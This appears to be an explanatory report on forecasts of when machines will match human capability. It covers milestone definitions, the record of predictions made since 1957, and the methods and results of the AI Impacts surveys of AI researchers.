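# Forecasts of computer and robot capability over the next twenty to fifty years, and their effect on AI safety research

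## What is being forecast, and who expects what

Forecasts of machine capability estimate when computers and robots will be able to do what people can do. The date matters to AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, because it determines how long researchers have to finish their work. The heads of several AI companies expect machines with human-level ability within a few years, and some of the researchers whom the news site Cybernews polled in October 2026 think such machines already exist, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Other researchers expect them only after 2100, and a few think nobody can build them.

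Twenty to fifty years from late 2026 is 2046 to 2076. Much of the dispute is over whether the main milestones will come before, during or after that period. Someone who expects human-level machines by 2030 thinks the world of 2050 will have had them for two decades, while someone who expects them in 2100 thinks the whole period will pass without them. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing which milestone each forecaster means.

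### The milestones

The best-known survey definition comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It says high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. HLMI could therefore arrive without any worker losing a job. The definition is still very demanding, because "every task" includes roofing and surgery, and "more cheaply" excludes a machine that does the work well but costs ten times a worker's wage.

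The same group asks about full automation of labour (FAOL). An occupation counts as automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives when that holds for every occupation. Respondents have consistently put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that reach HLMI ought to reach FAOL too, or come close. The round published in September 2026 has a gap of more than fifty years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues do not know why. People may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or thinking about truck drivers and surgeons one by one may make full automation seem harder. The HLMI question also included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question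 did not. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption, despite the instruction to consider feasibility.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research institute RAND, wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording expressly excludes. It also defines HLMI in the words of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses a third definition, in which the H stands for "human-level" and machines must do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Forecast dates for these three versions of HLMI do not belong on one chart because the definitions differ.

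The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is looser still. Definitions share the idea of AI at or above human level across most intellectual work, but the details differ between organisations. OpenAI's definition, quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The same paper mentions press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. RAND Europe (2025) counts only economically useful cognitive work. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks and leaves out robotics. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a well-educated adult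 across ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and vision, and deliberately leave out motor skills.

Superintelligence means AI far above the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Genewein and colleagues define it more concretely as AI that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. They specify 2010 technology so that the hypothetical experts cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

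Three more terms appear in the forecasting models. Transformative AI, a term from the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects rather than its skills. Top-human-expert-dominating AI matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Full automation of AI research means AI systems do all or nearly all of the work of making better AI systems.

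To see how much these differences matter, suppose a company builds a system that does all desk work, from tax returns to software, as well as a good professional and for less money. It cannot repair a boiler, because no existing robot could carry out its instructions in a cramped cupboard.

| Milestone | Has the desk-work system reached it? |
|---|---|
| AGI, as defined by Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, if it can do everything in their ten areas; physical skill does not count |
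| AGI, as defined by Genewein and colleagues | Yes |
| AGI, as defined by RAND Europe | Yes |
| AGI, as defined by OpenAI | Arguable: it depends on whether desk work makes up most economically valuable work |
| HLMI, as defined in *Forecasting AI Progress* | No, if manual tasks make up more than a tenth of the list |
| HLMI, as defined by Grace and colleagues | No: repairing a boiler is a task |
| FAOL | No: heating engineer is an occupation |
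| Superintelligence | No: it works at the level of a good professional |

If this system appeared in 2032 and a robot that could repair boilers followed in 2055, forecasts of "AGI in 2032" and "HLMI in 2055" would both be right. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises a similar possibility, that AI might automate significant parts of the economy before it can fold clothes.

*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes the conditions for a first general AI set by Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. One condition is a robot that can assemble a model car, so a system that can do only desk work would fail. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system could meet every Metaculus condition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of the conditions tests long projects or new scientific ideas.

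### Capability, use and effect

Two people who agree on a definition may still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that capability widely in products and ordinary work. Societal transformation begins when the effects appear at scale in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. The desk-work system might run in a laboratory in 2032, sit in most offices by 2038 and appear in national productivity figures in 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Computer scientists typically forecast the capability, while economists typically forecast the transformation.

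The gap between these events varies, so one cannot simply add, say, fifteen years to any capability forecast. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The gap depends on law, price, management and the developer's decision about release, none of which a capability forecast covers. Hendrycks and colleagues state explicitly that their AGI score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

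A forecast of economic effect also reveals little about capability. Someone who expects AI to add little to output by 2045 may doubt that machines will be very capable, or may expect very good machines that firms adopt slowly.

Large effects could also come without AGI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years, so abilities that only a few organisations can now afford would become commonplace even if the best systems stopped improving. A system well short of AGI might also help an attacker break into computer networks or misuse biology before it is widely used or shows up in economic statistics. For safety research, the date a capability first appears is therefore often the one that matters, while a ministry planning for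 unemployment has more time to watch the labour market. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in wargames run in 2024 gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### A timeline is a set of probabilities

A timeline is properly a curve that gives the probability, for each year, that the milestone has arrived by then, though people commonly state it as a single year. The curve starts near zero and rises, and the year in which it crosses 50% is the median year.

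Grace and colleagues build such curves from only three points per respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. A respondent might give a 10% chance within eight years, 50% within twenty-five and 90% within eighty. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's points and then average the curves of all respondents. Newspapers usually report the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

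That year hides a good deal. Take two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, who are thinking of the same milestone.

| Chance of arrival by the end of | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 20% |
| 2045 | 30% | 46% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 82% | 56% |
| 2076 | 98% | 65% |

Ada and Ben both give 2050 as their median year for the milestone, but they spread their probability differently. Ada puts 68% between 2046 and 2076, while Ben puts 19% there. Ben thinks arrival by 2030 is twenty times as likely as Ada does, and he also gives a 35% chance that the milestone comes after 2076 or never. A government that knew only their medians would prepare for arrival around the middle of the century, which Ben thinks is rather unlikely.

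Averaging forecasts across a group can also make the median unstable. If half of a panel is sure a capability will arrive in the 2030s and the other half is sure it will arrive in the 2090s, the averaged probability curve rises to 50%, stays flat for half a century and then rises again. One more respondent on either side would move the median by about fifty years, although the panel's views would have barely changed.

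A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so the survey method cannot represent a respondent's belief that HLMI may never arrive; it can only push that person's date far into the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* avoids this problem by reporting both the probability that AGI will occur and the median year if it does. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that AGI will occur is therefore giving only a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it will occur by that median year, so quoting the year alone overstates the forecaster's confidence.

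The tails should also be wide because errors in the assumed growth rate compound. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware, grows about tenfold a year. If the true figure were fivefold, the total after ten years would be about a thousand times smaller. They warn that, with so much room for error, a mean or median forecast may not be very informative for decision-makers.

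### Three groups of forecasters

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups. Language models drafted most of their review, and the human authors checked and revised it. The groups are ideal types rather than clusters found in data, but they still give a useful overview of expert opinion.

Scaling maximalists, as the review calls them, expect present designs to reach AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, given more computing power, more data, incremental improvements and growing help from AI in the research itself. Their main reason is that performance has improved predictably over several orders of magnitude of computing power, and they see no principled reason for the improvement to stop at any particular point. The review's example is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that he expected models at the level of Nobel laureates in several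 fields within one to two years.

Paradigm shift advocates accept deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, as a sound foundation but think it insufficient by itself. Some expect a few targeted inventions to supply what is missing in the mid-2030s or 2040s, while others see deeper limits and expect it to take until the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan, and he has proposed a different architecture. A stronger version of the view is that present systems also lack the creativity to invent their own successors. If that is right, human researchers will have to find the missing ideas, and AI help with research will not speed progress enough to meet the early forecasts.

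Economic skeptics may accept that AGI is near, but they expect AI to change the economy slowly however capable it is, because regulation, reorganisation and physical infrastructure take time. They tend to forecast economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

One person can be both a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic. She might expect larger models to reach AGI by 2030 and also expect most people in 2040 to have much the same jobs as now. These views are compatible because the first is about what machines will be able to do and the second is about what firms and governments will do with them. The review's text allows for this combination, but its summary table lists rapid diffusion among the assumptions of scaling maximalists, so no row fits someone who holds both views.

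Agreeing on terms would remove only part of the disagreement between these groups. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they share a definition.

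## Predictions made between 1957 and 2009, and what became of them

People have published forecasts of machine intelligence with target dates since the 1950s, and some can now be checked because their dates have passed. Most of the famous ones failed, and many people take that as a reason to discount today's forecasts. Judging that argument requires checking the original forecasts, because later writers have misdated or misquoted several of them.

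### The early optimists

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four predictions.

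The chess prediction is the easiest to check. Simon and Newell gave it ten years, until 1967, but it took forty. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997. The other three predictions are harder to score. Simon and Newell didn't say which critics or theorems would count, and their psychology prediction included qualitative statements, which could arguably cover a theory written in ordinary prose.

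By their own account, Simon and Newell had few programs to cite. One played a fair game of checkers, several played rudimentary chess, and one, which they had written with J. C. Shaw, could prove theorems. Early researchers drew large conclusions from such programs partly because they thought that getting a machine to play chess well would show them how to make one think in general. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a history of the field that describes this belief. The belief was mistaken, because Deep Blue played better chess than anyone alive but could do nothing else.

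Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965, while Muehlhauser traces the sentence to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985, and the prediction failed in either case. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. A firm with too few machines to do all its work may still give people the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest. Simon also began one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically", which suggests that he was distinguishing what machines could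 do from how they would be used, and that he did predict full capability.

The British mathematician I. J. Good was more open about his uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. Neither machine arrived within the range he gave.

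Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". People more often quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach reported Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up.

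Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described seeing the Stanford robot Shakey hurry from office to office when nobody had demonstrated anything for him. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". What Minsky expected in 1970 remains unclear. He later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981. A fair list of failed predictions would use the 1967 sentence, which Minsky published himself.

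### What other researchers expected

Simon, Good and Minsky were unusually willing to name dates in public. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, and he published the results in 1973. In Muehlhauser's version, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years and 42% later than that. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives slightly different figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

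Those who said "within twenty years" had been proved wrong by 1992. The period given by those who said twenty to fifty years ended in 2022, when few people would have claimed that a machine had an adult's general intelligence. Nobody has yet proved the largest group wrong. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

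AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median answer in Michie's poll at fifty years, further off than the median in most surveys since 2005. That figure is rough because Michie seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the true median could be anywhere in between. Still, his respondents were clearly more cautious than the famous optimists.

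After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Pessimism was still common in 2006, when the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth College asked the audience how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that of the 123 people who answered, 50 said more than fifty years and 50 said never.

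Meanwhile, some futurists had returned to predicting early dates. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, but his later date, 2030, has not yet passed.

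The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. His 2005 book put the "singularity", a transformation of human life by far superior machine intelligence, at 2045. Neither date has arrived, but two projects have scored predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* summarises the results. For 2009, about as many predictions were rated true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, 52% were rated false, and the false and weakly false together outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one.

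### Predictions that were too cautious

In 1989 a French magazine asked Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world champion. He replied, "Ridiculous!", in the translation given in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*. Two leading grandmasters, Portisch and Larsen, had already lost to machines. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

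The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus has a mixed record. He wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", which RealClearBooks accepts was true at the time. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, he argued that programmers could capture only two of four kinds of intelligent activity. Progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. Taken literally, this prediction now looks wrong, since today's language models run on digital computers. But Muehlhauser reads "digital computer" in Dreyfus as shorthand for a computer programmed with the hand-written symbolic rules of the day, and on that reading he finds the critique largely correct and impressive in hindsight.

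Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a more accurate forecast than the enthusiasts or the sceptics. He wrote in 1963 that simulating the brain's nerve cells on a computer had a long-range future, but that he expected few spectacular results for ten or twenty years. Networks loosely modelled on nerve cells came to dominate AI only in the 2010s and now underlie most of it.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

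By choosing among examples like these, a writer can make forecasters look either too optimistic or too pessimistic. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to avoid this by using a large collection of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a safety research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year of 50% probability if the forecaster gave one. If a forecaster had dated only partial AI or only superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

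Predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). One cynical explanation is that a date about twenty years away is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to check during his career. Armstrong and Sotala say there is only weak evidence that experts prefer this range, and two-thirds of the "expert" predictions fell outside it, so the old joke that AI is always twenty years away is an exaggeration. They also found no support for the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

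Armstrong and Sotala expected poor forecasts even before looking at the data. Experts judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish problems that need only work from those that need new insight. A manager can estimate how long a known job will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters who date AI to the year computers will match the brain's processing speed are treating it as a known job, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that they often fail to show that no new ideas are needed.

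Their comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The pair had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". Kurzweil and Good therefore appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction. AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters by field of work, and Armstrong worked out new figures for its four groups:

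| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working directly towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and the clustering is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about the future. Presumably many of them made that choice because they already thought AGI was near.

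AI Impacts cleaned the collection for its own analysis, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few predictions, leaving 65. Forecasters looked about as far ahead before 2000 as they did later, which is not surprising because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. All six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than the overall median of thirty years. If early forecasters had been no different from later ones, the chance of this would be about 1.6%, the same as getting six heads in six coin tosses.

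The collection holds fewer than 65 independent opinions. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews from 2011 and 2012. People who search for predictions find those of people they already know about, and MIRI had close ties to the futurists. A search that began among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

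### Whether past failure counts against present forecasts

The argument from past failure is partly sound. If two predicted dates for the same event are fifty years apart, at least one must be off by more than twenty years, so where such gaps are common, many forecasts must be badly wrong. Forecasters have also been overconfident. Karnofsky cites a study that judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* to be accurate, while Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as having been 90 to 95% confident in them.

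Karnofsky thinks forecasters can be this overconfident and still have some foresight. He commissioned a check of predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made, outside their fiction, about events at least thirty years ahead. Of the predictions the scorers could settle, 44% of Asimov's, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's were correct. These rates mean little without knowing how hard the predictions were, and Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, has a stake in whether long-range forecasts can be trusted. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that many old forecasts are too vague to score. These findings are a reason to distrust anyone who confidently names a single year, and to spread probability over many years.

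The record of failed predictions is no reason to think human-level AI is far away. Until such a machine exists, only forecasts whose dates have passed can fail, so the failures are all predictions that were too early. A forecast of 2100 cannot fail before then unless the machine arrives sooner. In 1996, every failed prediction of a computer chess champion had been too early, and Kasparov's dismissal of the idea had not yet been proved wrong. Someone reasoning from that record would have expected a long wait, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year.

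Armstrong and Sotala made a version of this mistake when they observed that 15 failed predictions had much the same spread of time horizons as the whole collection, and concluded that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts explains why that does not follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty people predicted when AI would arrive, ten saying in ten years, ten in twenty and ten in thirty. If no AI has appeared by the end of 2010, sixty of the ninety forecasts have failed. Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts were. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons, on average, than the full set. If the horizons are similar, forecasters' habits have probably changed over time.

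Even a person who says "twenty years" every year may be reasoning properly. If she thinks AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it has not already arrived, her median estimate stays twenty years away as each year passes without it. She would need a reason to think the yearly chance had changed before giving a different answer.

Most of the well-known failed forecasts came from a few people between 1956 and 1973 who shared a belief about how much their first programs had achieved, so the failures don't amount to many separate tests. That belief proved wrong over the following decades, and anyone who held it was right to move their dates later, as Good did. But they were choosing between dates such as 1978 and 1994, which have all passed. Choosing between 2030 and 2100 requires evidence about present systems, and people who predict 2100 have had no more feedback on their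 judgement than people who predict 2030. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, though panels have scored some shorter-range forecasts since 2022.

The old collection supports a modest correction to publicly announced dates. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although about half of the comparisons showed little difference. People with a striking view are more likely to announce it. Correcting for this would turn a publicly announced 2035 into about 2045.

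## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys collect forecasts from researchers, most of whom would not otherwise have made one public. AI Impacts has run the longest series. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it asked people who publish at leading AI venues almost the same questions. The table gives the year in which each round's pooled forecast reaches a 50% chance of arrival. Grace and colleagues report the first three rounds and Portfolio the fourth.

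| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059. Small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved the date to 2060, so both years appear in the literature.

In the latest figures, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is forecast for shortly before 2046, and full automation of labor (FAOL) for two decades after 2076. The two definitions describe nearly the same event, so anyone quoting either date needs to know how AI Impacts arrived at it.

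### Four rounds in eight years

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round. Respondents also made forecasts for narrower tasks, expecting machines to beat people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT was already writing school essays in 2023, so the researchers were probably a little too cautious on that task.

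AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents, and the forecast date for HLMI hardly changed. Sixteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 people responded and the date moved thirteen years earlier. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had received the same form of the question and found that sampling alone would almost never produce so large a difference (p = 0.0001). They had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the others.

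The forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks included in both rounds, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech, dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds than in the first. The HLMI shift therefore looks more like a change in researchers' general outlook than the sum of revised estimates for particular skills. However, HLMI depends on the hardest task, so its date can shift a good deal while the average date for individual tasks stays the same.

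For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the previous year's survey had 2,778 respondents. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by 27 years, from 45 in the 2016 round to 18 in the 2024 round. Eight of those years are the time that passed between the two rounds, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion.

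Other surveys are hard to add to the AI Impacts series because they used different milestones. Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The newest AI Impacts survey gave a similar result, but Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI requires only that machines do most professions as well as a typical person. Researchers therefore now expect considerably more capable machines by about the same year.

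In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues recontacted some of the 2016 respondents for *Forecasting AI Progress*. Surveying the same people again helps distinguish changes in opinion from changes in the sample. But Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of their data as not directly comparable.

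### From three answers to one year

Respondents type three numbers into text boxes. AI Impacts later fits a curve to each respondent's numbers and averages the curves, so respondents never see the curve that represents their opinion.

Two invented respondents, Clara and Dan, answering at the end of 2025, illustrate the effect of the averaging. Clara gives HLMI a 10% chance within a year and a half, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 33 years, so her median year is 2035. Dan gives 10% within 11 years, 50% within 75 and 90% within 249, so his is 2100. Both sets of answers fit an exponential curve, the simplest kind of gamma curve, in which the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the number of years to the person's median.

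| Chance of arrival by the end of | Clara | Dan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 9% | 29% |
| 2049 | 81% | 20% | 50% |
| 2067 | 95% | 32% | 63% |
| 2100 | 99% | 50% | 75% |

The pooled median of Clara's and Dan's forecasts is 2049, which is earlier than 2067, the midpoint between Clara's median of 2035 and Dan's of 2100. Pooling averages their probabilities, and by 2049 Clara's is about 80% and Dan's is about 20%, for an average of 50%.

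If Dan becomes more certain, keeping 2100 as his median but giving only a 2% chance of arrival by 2080, the pooled median moves to about 2080, because his 2% and Clara's 98% for that year average to 50%. That is three decades later than before, although neither of them has changed their own median.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows why averaging the years that people name fails. In the 2023 round, among respondents who named the number of years until HLMI had an even chance, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Averaging probabilities limits how much one person can change the result, because a probability can't go above 100%.

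An average of probabilities barely reflects how confident the doubters are. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, which is ten times more doubtful, the average is still 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, another way to combine forecasts, gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not apply it to the survey because many respondents gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the result. He used the median of the probabilities instead, but says he has very little confidence that it is better than the mean.

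He also found that the gamma curve often distorts what people said. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it may not pass through all three points it is fitted to. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted all the answers with curves that pass through every point, and the pooled forecast barely changed, so the poor fits do not explain the headline dates, though they matter for anyone studying individual opinions.

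### Two ways to ask for a date

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two versions of its question about when HLMI will arrive. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. A respondent with settled views would give the same probability distribution in either version.

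The two versions of the question produced very different answers in 2023. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities version gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent to the fixed-years version gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. After curve-fitting and averaging, the pooled median was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. If AI Impacts had asked the same researchers only one version, its headline forecast would have been 2040 or 2057. It published 2047 because it gives the two versions equal weight, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know which is more accurate.

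A similar difference appears with narrower questions, such as those Adamczewski examined about the job of retail salesperson. When asked in 2023 about the year 2043, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job better and more cheaply. But about 85% of those asked instead for the year in which the chance reaches 50% named 2043 or earlier.

The reason for this is unclear. Respondents asked for the probability ten years from now can easily write zero, whereas those asked when the probability will reach 10% must name a year, and may feel that a very distant one looks foolish. The difference in wording moved the date by 17 years, more than the change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

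The trend toward earlier dates is more reliable than any single date. AI Impacts used both versions of the question in every round, so the effect of wording should be roughly the same each time and is unlikely to explain a shift between rounds. In 2023, even the fixed-years group expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the pooled respondents in 2022.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

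The difference between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, at 56 years or more in every round. Answers to another question in the 2023 survey give little support to the idea that this is because people picture physical work when they read "occupation". Before dating FAOL, respondents had to name a job that they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. The most common answers fell under computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts, media and sport (39). Some work in healthcare and in the arts, media and sport is physical, but respondents mostly named professions that need little manual skill, and many seem to have thought of jobs much like their own.

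The questions about particular jobs that came before FAOL seem a more likely cause, since respondents who dated HLMI weren't asked them. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who reads "every task" and forms a general impression. AI Impacts could test this by leaving those questions out for half of the respondents.

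Other answers in the same survey are hard to reconcile with a long gap between HLMI and full automation. The median respondent, asked to suppose that HLMI exists, gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty years. If that is right, full automation should probably follow HLMI within three decades, but the median forecasts for the two were almost seven decades apart.

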